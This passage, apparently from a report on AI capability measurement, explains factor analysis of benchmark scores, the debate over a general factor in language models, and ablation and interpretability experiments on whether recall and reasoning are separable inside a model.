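A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship. It is 1 when they fit a rising line exactly, 0 when they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 when they fit a falling line exactly. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively. He proposed that one hidden variable, general intelligence or g, affects scores on all the tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the typical correlation between such tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

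Factor analysis is a way of working out how many hidden variables a set of correlations requires. In its simplest form, it treats each score as the sum of two parts:

score = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is the hidden variable, and each model (or person) has one value of it. The loading is how strongly a test depends on the factor. The remainder is everything specific to the test, including luck. Scores and factor values are measured in standard deviations above or below the average, so loadings can be compared across tests.

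Suppose a recall test has a loading of 0.9, an abstraction test 0.8 and a causal reasoning test 0.7. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

- recall and abstraction: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- recall and causal reasoning: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- abstraction and causal reasoning: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Researchers can observe the correlations but not the factor, so they calculate the loadings from the correlations. Here, recall's squared loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. A test's squared loading is the share of its variance (how much its scores differ between models) that the factor accounts for. The three squared loadings, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, average about 0.65, so this factor accounts for about 65% of the variance in the three tests. A general factor accounts for most of the variance across many tests.

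Three tests can't show that one factor is enough, since three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Four tests have six correlations, which four loadings may not reproduce. If they don't, researchers add a second factor, then more if needed. To decide when to stop, they often use parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those in random data of the same size.

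Principal component analysis is a related method that finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. It has no remainder, so the quirks of each test count as part of what it sums up. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for this share of the variance:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

The first principal component explains 20% of the variance in five uncorrelated tests and 58% in five tests that correlate at 0.47, as the human tests do. A share above half is therefore easy to reach with only a few tests.

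### Scores that follow the format

Two tests can also correlate because they use the same question format. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking for this by measuring at least two capacities with at least two methods each. Scores for one capacity in different formats should correlate more strongly than scores for different capacities in one format. Kearns (2025) applies the same idea to AI benchmarks in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. If two mathematics benchmarks correlate no more strongly with each other than with a geography quiz, the scores are no evidence that the benchmarks measure anything specifically mathematical.

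Suppose four models take tests of abstraction and causal reasoning, each in a multiple-choice version and a version with written answers:

| Model | Abstraction, multiple choice | Causal reasoning, multiple choice | Abstraction, written | Causal reasoning, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| X | 80 | 90 | 50 | 60 |
| Y | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Z | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.8, and so do the two written tests. But the two abstraction tests correlate at only 0.4, as do the two causal reasoning tests, so these scores fail Campbell and Fiske's check. Model Y comes third on both multiple-choice tests and first on both written tests.

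All six correlations between the tests are positive, so a strong first component accounts for 60% of the variance. The second component, which separates multiple choice from written answers, accounts for 30%. The difference between abstraction and causal reasoning accounts for only 10%. If someone averaged the two formats and published separate abstraction and causal reasoning scores for each model, the difference between those scores would reflect only that 10%.

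In real tests too, how models rank on abstraction can depend on the answer format. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave models 200 text versions of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the missing cell of a three-by-three pattern. With eight options to choose from, Grok 4 Fast got 69% right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 56% and GPT-5 got 54%. When the models had to write the missing cell themselves, GPT-5 rose to 60.5%, Grok fell to 55.5% and Claude fell to 38.5%, so GPT-5 went from last of the three to first on the same puzzles. This may be partly because GPT-5 reasoned at length before answering, while the researchers had turned this off for the other two.

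### Early results: three factors or one?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. They found that three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to have higher reasoning scores and lower language modelling scores. This is some evidence that the abilities can vary separately, since a single general ability could not be both higher and lower in the same models.

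With 29 models, though, the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. The researchers also chose the factors' names themselves, and some of the tasks fit those names awkwardly. The tasks most closely tied to the "reasoning" factor included a test of social bias and a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The language modelling factor may partly reflect format, because three of its four main tasks used the same measure of how well a model predicts text.

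Ilić and Gignac started from a theory of human abilities instead. The 2024 version of their paper sorted 12 tests into four abilities: reasoning about new problems, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. They collected scores for 3,862 models, many of them near copies of one another, and cut these to 591 reasonably distinct ones. The tests did not separate into these four abilities. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and the only other factor combined knowledge with reading. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the average for humans.

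Some of the tests were poor measures of the four abilities, so the results don't show that the abilities are the same in models. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a short description, was supposed to measure reasoning. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the two other reasoning tests, both mathematical, but at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which was supposed to measure reading. Ilić and Gignac themselves call their reasoning tests acceptable at best.

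The two studies also disagree less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlate with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so one could put a general factor above them. Theories of human intelligence often have this structure, with broad abilities such as reasoning and memory under a single general factor, g.

### A general factor that may be weakening

More recent data still have a strong general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

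Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the pattern has changed over time. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and advanced science, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance. Some of this arises because later models are better at everything, and removing the trend with release date lowered the figure to 77%.

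Krakauer then grouped the models by release date, using four of the benchmarks to include more models and all five where there were enough scores:

| Released | First component, four benchmarks | First component, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | Too few models |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
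| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | Too few models |

The last group includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, but its four models are far too few to show that reasoning models split the general factor in two. Four sets of four random numbers would typically give a first component of around 60%, because so few points easily line up by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that this group is too small to test.

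The fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks is better supported, though it compares seven models with seven others. Krakauer attributes it to developers starting to specialise. Another possible cause is the rise in the average score from 59% to 80% over the same period. As scores approach the maximum, models differ less in ability on the test, and more of the remaining differences come from slips and oddities of wording. Correlations then fall even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

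Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He reads this as a trade-off in which gains in one ability come at the expense of another, but most of the effect is an artefact of the subtraction. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. A high remainder on one benchmark must be offset by lower remainders on others, and five such remainders will correlate at −0.25 on average whatever the models are like. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and advanced science stayed positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and programming (0.53), which suggests some real groups of abilities under the general factor.

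### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns suspects that the general factor is mostly a proxy for a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (chiefly connection weights). Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. People have no equivalent setting that raises all their abilities at once.

Kearns compared 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared, and model size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. After Kearns adjusted each subtask for model size, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

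Size therefore explains some of the general factor, but 0.48 is still about as high as the correlation between human mental tests. The amount and quality of training text also raise many scores together. They can differ greatly between models of the same size, and Kearns did not adjust for them.

Kearns also argues that including size in the analysis shows that the dominant factor is illusory, because the new analysis has two large factors (41% and 36%) and a smaller one (14%). But the new analysis also converted the scores to a scale that allows for guessing and for the 100% limit on scores. When Kearns changed only the scale, the factors were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%). The rescaling, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have split the dominant factor. So the number of large factors can depend on the scale used for the scores.

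### What could produce a single factor

A general factor, or g, summarises correlations that could have causes other than a single underlying capacity. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical regularity from g as a cause, and describes several theories in which g is a regularity but not a cause.

One is the psychologist Godfrey Thomson's 1916 theory that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities, and each test depends equally on 80 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will share about 64 abilities, so they will correlate at about 64/80 = 0.8. By the formula above, the first component of five such tests would account for 84% of the variance, although none of the 100 abilities is general.

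Abilities can also strengthen one another as they develop. A child who reads well learns more history, and knowing some history makes reading easier. Or a common cause can improve several unrelated abilities. Expensive cars, for example, tend to have better brakes, engines and stereos. Likewise, developers with more computing power and better data can improve a model's recall and its causal reasoning at the same time, even if the two are separate capacities.

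Suppose a company sells a program that contains both LOOK-UP and EQUATION, and uses the table of falling distances whenever it has an entry. Each year's version has a longer table and a more accurate formula. Across versions, the scores for remembering measurements and for calculating new distances would rise together, and a factor analysis would give one strong factor. Yet an engineer could delete the table and leave the formula working. Comparing the versions' scores could not show that the two capacities are separable in this way. That takes experiments on a single version, ideally ones that produce a double dissociation, in which one change damages only the first capacity and another damages only the second.

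### Why separate scores don't prove separate capacities

A low correlation between two tests doesn't show that they measure different capacities, either. Two tests of the same capacity can have a low correlation if one is so easy that every model scores between 97% and 99%, because most of the differences between those scores will come from slips. The correlation can also be low if some models saw the answers to one test in training, or if the tests use different formats, as in the example of models W to Z.

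Haznitrama and colleagues also gave models Raven's matrices as images. Scores on these correlated strongly (0.87) with scores on ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark of grid puzzles, but hardly at all (0.09) with the average of 11 general benchmarks. This gap may partly reflect differences in vision rather than a capacity for abstraction that is separate from general ability, because the image version also tests how well models process images. Models did worse on images than on text, whereas people got about 81% of the image puzzles right and only about 44% of the text ones. The strong correlation also comes from only six models.

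### What a single score leaves out

None of these studies set out to measure recall, abstraction, causal reasoning, grounding and generalisation separately. The factor analyses used benchmarks that already had scores for many models, and most of these mix several capacities. Haznitrama and colleagues also wrote new tests, including the text versions of Raven's matrices, but gave them to only ten models, too few for a factor analysis. A question in MMLU, the large set of exam questions, may require a fact, an inference or both. BIG-Bench Hard has a subtask on causal judgement, but in Kearns's analysis it grouped with the subtasks on detecting sarcasm and picking out funny alterations to names. None of the studies compared each model's scores on familiar cases with its scores on matched cases that differed from its training data, so they provide little evidence about generalisation.

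Comparing the five capacities would require a purpose-built study. Researchers could test recall, abstraction and causal reasoning in two formats each, on both familiar and unfamiliar cases. For recall, the unfamiliar cases would use unfamiliar cues rather than unfamiliar facts. This would take 12 sets of questions and preferably a hundred or more models. Researchers could add tests of perceptual grounding but would have to investigate historical grounding through records.

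The existing results still give a rough idea of how much a single score loses. In the data from Ilić and Gignac, scores on a typical test had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, which leaves a standard deviation of

20 × √(1 − 0.656) ≈ 12 points

So even someone who knew a model's exact position on the general factor would often misjudge its score on a particular test by about 12 points. Little of this error is due to chance, because most of the tests were very reliable. That is a good reason to report results separately, although some of the error will come from differences in format rather than in capacity.

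The general factor is also most useful for telling weak models from strong ones. Ilić and Gignac's sample ranged from models that could hardly do arithmetic to some of the best openly available models of early 2024. Two leading models will usually have similar overall scores, so the differences that matter to a hospital choosing between them will be in their results on particular tasks.

### Two lists of ten

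Other researchers have drawn up lists of capacities without first getting statistical evidence for them. Both lists below are attempts to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took ten components from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists built up from a century of factor analysis. Each component is worth 10% of a total score, and 100% would mean matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%:

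| Component (each out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The individual scores are much more useful than the total. A reader who sees only 57% can't tell that GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. The total also gives auditory processing the same weight as reasoning, which would make little sense for a model that only has to read medical notes.

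A bigger concern is that the list comes from studies of people. Ilić and Gignac drew their four abilities from the same theory, and these did not show up as separate in language models. Kearns calls it misguided to apply whole systems of human abilities to models, since they aren't built like people. The components could still be a sensible checklist for testing, but evidence from people doesn't show that they are distinct in a machine.

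Ryan Burnell, who led the 2023 study of 29 models, later worked on a framework at Google DeepMind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. A system would get a profile showing what share of a representative sample of adults it outperforms on each faculty, instead of a total score. The profiles published so far are of hypothetical systems. The framework requires testing each faculty in several formats, which should allow Campbell and Fiske's check.

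The five capacities fit into the two lists only roughly:

| Capacity | Burnell and colleagues (2026) | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Memory | General knowledge; long-term memory retrieval |
| Abstraction | Concept formation, under learning | Induction, under on-the-spot reasoning |
| Causal reasoning | Closest to reasoning, with causal knowledge under memory | No separate component |
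| Grounding | Perception, including combining the senses | Visual and auditory processing |
| Generalisation | Not a faculty, but the test questions should be unseen | Solving novel problems, under on-the-spot reasoning |

Burnell and colleagues say that their faculties describe what a system can do, not how it does it, so that the list applies to any kind of system. This puts them close to Dr Benchmark, and even a complete profile would not tell Dr Decode what she wants to know. But they partly depart from this approach when they say that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, because a tester can't rule out pattern matching without some evidence of how the system gets its answers.

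Neither list has a component called understanding. This shows that researchers can follow the reporting thesis and describe a system's abilities in great detail without judging whether it understands. It supports the replacement thesis much less, because both lists use the word to define their components. Hendrycks and colleagues describe general knowledge as a factual understanding of the world, and Burnell and colleagues define language comprehension as the ability to understand the meaning of a text.

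## Whether the capacities come apart inside a single model

Researchers can test whether a model uses the same parts for recall as for reasoning by damaging part of it and seeing which of its scores fall. Neuropsychologists have long reasoned this way about people with brain injuries. Comparing many models can't show whether recall and reasoning share parts within any one of them.

### From brain injuries to neural networks

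Damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* cites this as a typical double dissociation, because each injury impairs one capacity and spares the other. Neuropsychologists infer from this pattern that the two capacities are at least partly independent.

One half of a double dissociation is much weaker evidence than both halves, because the damaged task may simply be harder. Suppose speaking and comprehension drew on a single resource, and a patient needed 80% of it to speak but only 40% to comprehend. An injury that left 60% would destroy speech and spare comprehension. But no injury to that resource could do the reverse, since anyone with enough for the harder task has enough for the easier one. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*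 proves more generally that two scores can't show a double dissociation if both rise with one shared quantity and depend on nothing else. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* notes that a single dissociation can also arise because one test is less sensitive than the other.

Researchers can do the equivalent of injuring a neural network through ablation, which means switching off chosen parts or replacing their activity. They can damage a copy, test it, and start again with the intact original. The program that combined LOOK-UP and EQUATION would show a clean double dissociation, since an engineer could delete either the table or the formula and leave the other working.

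Language models contain attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process the information at each word. According to *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), damage to feed-forward layers makes a model's output vague or formulaic, while damage to attention layers produces different symptoms. Almost any damage harms some networks, so researchers also need to test random damage of the same size. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of disabling attention components that seemed to have particular roles in logic problems. In Qwen3 models, this did far more harm than disabling random components. In Mistral, disabling random components also did a lot of harm, so the targeted tests revealed little about the components' roles.

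Even a double dissociation doesn't show that two tasks have nothing in common. In the earlier illustration of Thomson's theory, two tests each used 80 of 100 small abilities and shared 64 of them, leaving 16 unique to each. Destroying either set of 16 would lower one score without affecting the other, even though the tests share four-fifths of their abilities. *Systemic neuropsychology* likewise notes that double dissociations can arise in networks without separate modules.

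### Removing the weights that few texts need

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorised text from a model without first labelling which text it had memorised. They reasoned that weights used to recite one passage matter a great deal for that passage and hardly at all for other texts, while weights used for grammar matter for nearly everything. They tested this on OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

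1. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens and estimated the curvature of its errors, meaning how sharply the errors would rise if somebody nudged the weights in a given direction.
2. They split the weights of certain feed-forward layers into components and ranked these by their average curvature over all the text.
3. In three of the model's 32 layers, they kept the components that made up 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest.
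4. They compared the edited model's scores with the original's.

| Task | Example | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | Work out whether "not true and false" is true or false | 95–106% |
| Facts, open book | Answer a trivia question with the relevant page supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts, closed book | Answer a trivia question from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | Add or subtract two-digit numbers | 66–74% |
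| Recitation | Continue a memorised passage word for word | 3–16% |

Merullo and colleagues found damage in only one direction, as they made no edit that harmed logic and spared recitation. Recitation could also be unusually fragile. In one of their tests, the model had to reproduce 48 tokens exactly. If the edit had left it with a 97% chance of getting each token right, it would have completed only about 0.97⁴⁸, or 23%, of the passages. But that error rate can't explain the result of their other test, which asked for just the last eight tokens of famous quotations. It would have left a score of 78%, and the actual score fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit does seem to have removed something that recitation needs and logic mostly doesn't.

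### Why arithmetic suffered

The mathematics result doesn't fit a simple division between recall and reasoning. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160, but then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised many small sums, as people memorise multiplication tables, or it may calculate them with precise components that few other tasks use. The edit sorts components by how widely the model uses them, so it would remove a rarely used rule as well as memorised sums and passages.

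Very commonly used facts might therefore also survive, and this is roughly what happened. The edited model was almost as good as before at naming a country's largest city, which comes up often in text, but its score for naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. So Merullo and colleagues separated widely used components from narrowly used ones, and both recall and reasoning use some of each.

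A single problem can require both recall and reasoning. In a word problem about how many pencils Maya has left, a model might retrieve 3 × 12 = 36 and then apply a stored method, subtracting the number she gave away. A score for mathematical reasoning would partly measure recall. A tester could separate the two by giving the model a calculator, or by marking the method and the arithmetic separately.

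### Damage in both directions

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for a double dissociation between recall and reasoning. They identified parts of Qwen2.5-7B that were more active in one kind of task than the other, then disabled them:

| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
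| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts | −2% | −2% |

This is the right pattern, but the experiment was very small. With 30 questions of each kind, a 15% drop amounts to four or five questions. Some of the reasoning questions also needed little reasoning. One asked which continent Paris is in, given that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe. A model could answer that from memory. The rest were puzzles about unfamiliar languages, which test reasoning better.

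A much larger experiment found several double dissociations, though not between recall and reasoning. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. The tasks covered four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated which artificial neurons (the network's computing units) contributed most to the difference in answers, and disrupted the top 0.1%.

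| Neurons disrupted | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Some of the contrast comes from near-duplicate tasks, since the formal domain included the same kinds of sum in digits and in words. Shared vocabulary could also make tasks in a domain look alike. Han and colleagues checked for this with GPT-2, an early model that had learned words about people and objects but could not do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed a division between language and everything else, but not among the three kinds of reasoning.

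These domains are mostly subject areas, not capacities as this report defines them. Physical reasoning is the closest to causal reasoning, but a model may be able to answer some of its questions, such as whether a calm lake reflects sunlight, by recall alone. The results are a good reason to report reasoning scores by domain, but they don't show whether a model uses different parts for recall, abstraction and causal reasoning within one domain.

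Whether two capacities appear separate in a model also depends on how researchers divide the model. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic and logic tasks used overlapping neurons, whereas Merullo and colleagues impaired a model's arithmetic and left its logic almost intact. They studied different models, but both results could hold for one model, because two tasks can share many neurons and still depend on different combinations of weights.

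### A direction between recall and reasoning

Instead of disabling parts, researchers can shift a model's overall activity. As a model processes a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these lists over questions that need reasoning, averaged them again over questions that need recall, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, r, is a direction from recall towards reasoning. They could then push the model along it by changing its activations h to

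h + α × r

where α sets the strength of the push. If r were (4, 1) and α were 0.1, activations of (2, 2) would become (2.4, 2.1). A negative α pushes the model towards recall.

Pushing Gemma2-9B towards reasoning raised its score on the reasoning questions of one benchmark from 29.2% to 44.7%, and pushing it towards recall raised its score on the recall questions from 37.5% to 50.1%. Other gains were much smaller, and Mistral-7B gained less than a percentage point on the same reasoning questions. Hong and colleagues tuned α for each kind of question, so these results show the effect of a well-chosen push.

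They then varied α. As they pushed further towards recall, four models got better at recall questions and worse at GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered grade-school word problems. A single shared resource could not produce these opposite changes. But the direction might control how a model approaches a question more than how well it can recall or reason. A pupil told to work everything out may do better at word problems and worse at quick facts without any change in her abilities. One of the models' errors fits this explanation. Asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher, Llama3-8B calculated a quarter of the original speed. After a push towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed doesn't change.

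Questions also spread out along the direction rather than falling into two clean groups. The more reasoning GPT-4o rated a question as needing, the further along the direction Llama3-8B's activations tended to lie, with a correlation of 0.84. Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle.

### Could a model contain a representation it doesn't use?

Being able to read something off a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* compares this with a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. An expert could find jet streams in its simulated winds, but nobody would say the climate model understands them.

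*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) illustrates the problem. In Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, one direction separated reasoning questions from factual ones with 99.75% accuracy on a set of 400. But a program that looked only at the words in the questions got 96% right, so the direction might mostly reflect the difference between mathematical vocabulary and trivia. This is less of a concern for Hong and colleagues' direction, which separated the two kinds of question across several subjects and in both English and Chinese.

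Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further in mathematics. The best direction for separating the questions had changed a lot (its average cosine similarity with the old one was 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), but the new direction separated them just as well. A researcher who keeps using the old direction after further training may therefore be measuring something else. Nabi didn't change anything inside the model to see whether its answers would change, so the experiment can't show whether either direction affected them.

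Interventions can show whether a model uses the information it encodes. Researchers decoded the board state from the activations of a network trained on Othello moves, then altered those activations to represent a board with one disc's colour changed. The network began to choose moves that were legal only on the altered board, which suggests that it used its record of the board to choose moves.

Intervening on part of a model doesn't show how that part works, however. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) describes research that located the layers carrying factual information in a GPT model. Changing those layers didn't reliably change the information, perhaps because the researchers had misidentified what the layers do. The paper adds that a part of the brain rarely corresponds to exactly one cognitive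 capacity. It would be surprising if language models had a separate part for each capacity on a list that people drew up for other reasons.

### How a network stopped memorising

Grokking is the clearest case of a network moving from recall to a general method. The network first memorises its training cases and does badly on new ones. Much later in training, it abruptly starts to get new ones right, usually as its internal solution becomes simpler. Beckmann and Queloz report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding* that a researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

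Their main example is a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113. Modular addition works like a clock, on which five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. There are 12,769 such sums, and the network saw only some of them in training. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

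By then the network was treating numbers as angles. It turned 55 steps round a circle of 113 steps, then another 71, and ended at 13. It also scored every possible answer c to a sum a + b by

cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / 113)

where k is the number of times the angle goes round as c runs through all 113 numbers. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 but 14 scores 0.998, which is hard to tell apart. With k = 20, 14 scores only 0.44, but 30 scores 0.998. The answer 30 gives itself away at k = 1, where it scores 0.59. The network combined five values of k, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

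Nanda and colleagues ablated this circuit (a group of parts that carry out one calculation) at various points in training to see how well the network did with memorised answers alone. They also ablated everything else to see how well it did with only the circuit. They found that the network memorised first, then built the circuit alongside the memorised answers, and finally discarded those answers. It discarded them because training penalised large weights, and keeping both added to the penalty. Without the penalty, the networks didn't grok.

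Accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect only in the last step. So for part of its training, the network contained a general method that a test on new sums would have badly underestimated. Dr Decode could have found that method by examining the network, while Dr Benchmark would have seen little beyond good recall. But this was a tiny network with a single task, and large models don't discard their memorised answers so neatly.

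### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers of it by what a model connects:

| Tier | What the model connects | Example | Closest capacities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | The Golden Gate Bridge | Abstraction and cross-modal grounding |
| State of the world | Things and facts about them | Marie Curie was a physicist | Recall |
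| Principled | Many facts, through a rule | Modular addition | Abstraction and generalisation |

The bridge example comes from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers trained a second network to rewrite the model's activations as combinations of a few items from a very long list. These items, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. One was active whenever the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in English, another language or a picture. It was only weakly active for similar bridges, so it wasn't a general feature for bridges or famous landmarks.

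The researchers then held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature can therefore change what the model writes, but such an extreme setting is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use. The Othello experiment is better evidence of ordinary use because it changed one disc and left a playable board.

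The tiers match the five capacities only loosely. Abstraction appears in two of them, because recognising the same bridge from different descriptions and finding a rule for addition both involve representing what different cases have in common. The middle tier includes keeping track of a changing Othello board, which is more than recall. Causal reasoning has no tier of its own. A principle might or might not be about causes, and a network that has learned the rule for modular addition can't predict what would happen if somebody closed a valve.

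Beckmann and Queloz also treat generalisation as a sign of principled understanding rather than another tier. The network's success on new sums matters to them because it suggests that the network has a rule, and the circuit confirms this. Their tiers describe how a model gets its answers. They could supplement a report on the capacities but not replace it, because a doctor would still need to know how often a model with a sound rule gives the right dose.

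### Many mechanisms behind one answer

A large model often uses several mechanisms for one task. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism that estimates the sum at roughly 92, another that computes the last digit, 5, and a third that gives the last two digits. Together they produce 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of memorised answers, rules of thumb and general circuits, and they cite Merullo and colleagues' results as evidence that such mixes are common.

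Redundant mechanisms make ablations harder to interpret. If two mechanisms can each produce the right answer, disabling one may leave the score unchanged even though the model normally uses it. A double dissociation might therefore show only which tasks lack a backup mechanism.

It also means that a model can contain a sound method and still give the wrong answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe research that found a circuit for judging whether an argument is logically valid, along with other mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible and can overwhelm it. If all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, then all apples are fruits. A model is more likely to accept that argument than an equally valid one concluding that some apples are institutions. People make similar mistakes, but Beckmann and Queloz think we are better at noticing and overriding a shortcut.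 A tester who used only sensible arguments would overestimate how reliably the model applies the circuit, and one who used only absurd arguments might miss the circuit entirely.

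## The objection that understanding lies in how the parts fit together

A program can contain the right parts and still be unable to use them together. Suppose a program contains EQUATION, the formula for falling objects, and a formula for trains (time = distance / speed). It correctly calculates that an object falls 19.6 metres in 2 seconds, and that a train moving at 20 metres per second takes 2 seconds to travel 40 metres. But it can't calculate how far an object falls while the train travels those 40 metres, because nothing passes the 2 from the train formula to EQUATION.

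A critic can use cases like this against any list of capacities:

1. To understand a subject is to grasp how its parts hang together.
2. A system could pass a separate test of each capacity and never bring the capacities together.
3. So passing all the separate tests does not amount to understanding.

The argument has a gap, because premise 1 is about the parts of a subject, such as the events that led to the American Civil War, while premise 2 is about the capacities of a system. A good test of causal reasoning already covers how the parts of a subject depend on one another. The critic has to add that grasping those connections takes several capacities working together, which is often true. To connect a patient's rash with a drug she took last week, a doctor has to recall what the drug can do, recognise this rash as an instance of it, and work out whether the rash would have appeared without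 the drug.

### What else seeing connections requires

Philosophers who think of understanding as seeing connections disagree about what else it takes. Zagzebski (2001), in *Recovering Understanding*, holds that we understand structures, such as a car, a piece of music or a person's character, and that understanding them involves representing them in a form other than statements, such as diagrams. She also thinks we can always tell when we understand: "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands".

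Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, replies that this can't be true of natural phenomena. Suppose you find your refrigerator warm, notice that it is unplugged, and think you understand why it stopped working. But a short circuit broke it, and somebody unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. You saw a connection and felt that you understood, but you were wrong about why the refrigerator stopped working.

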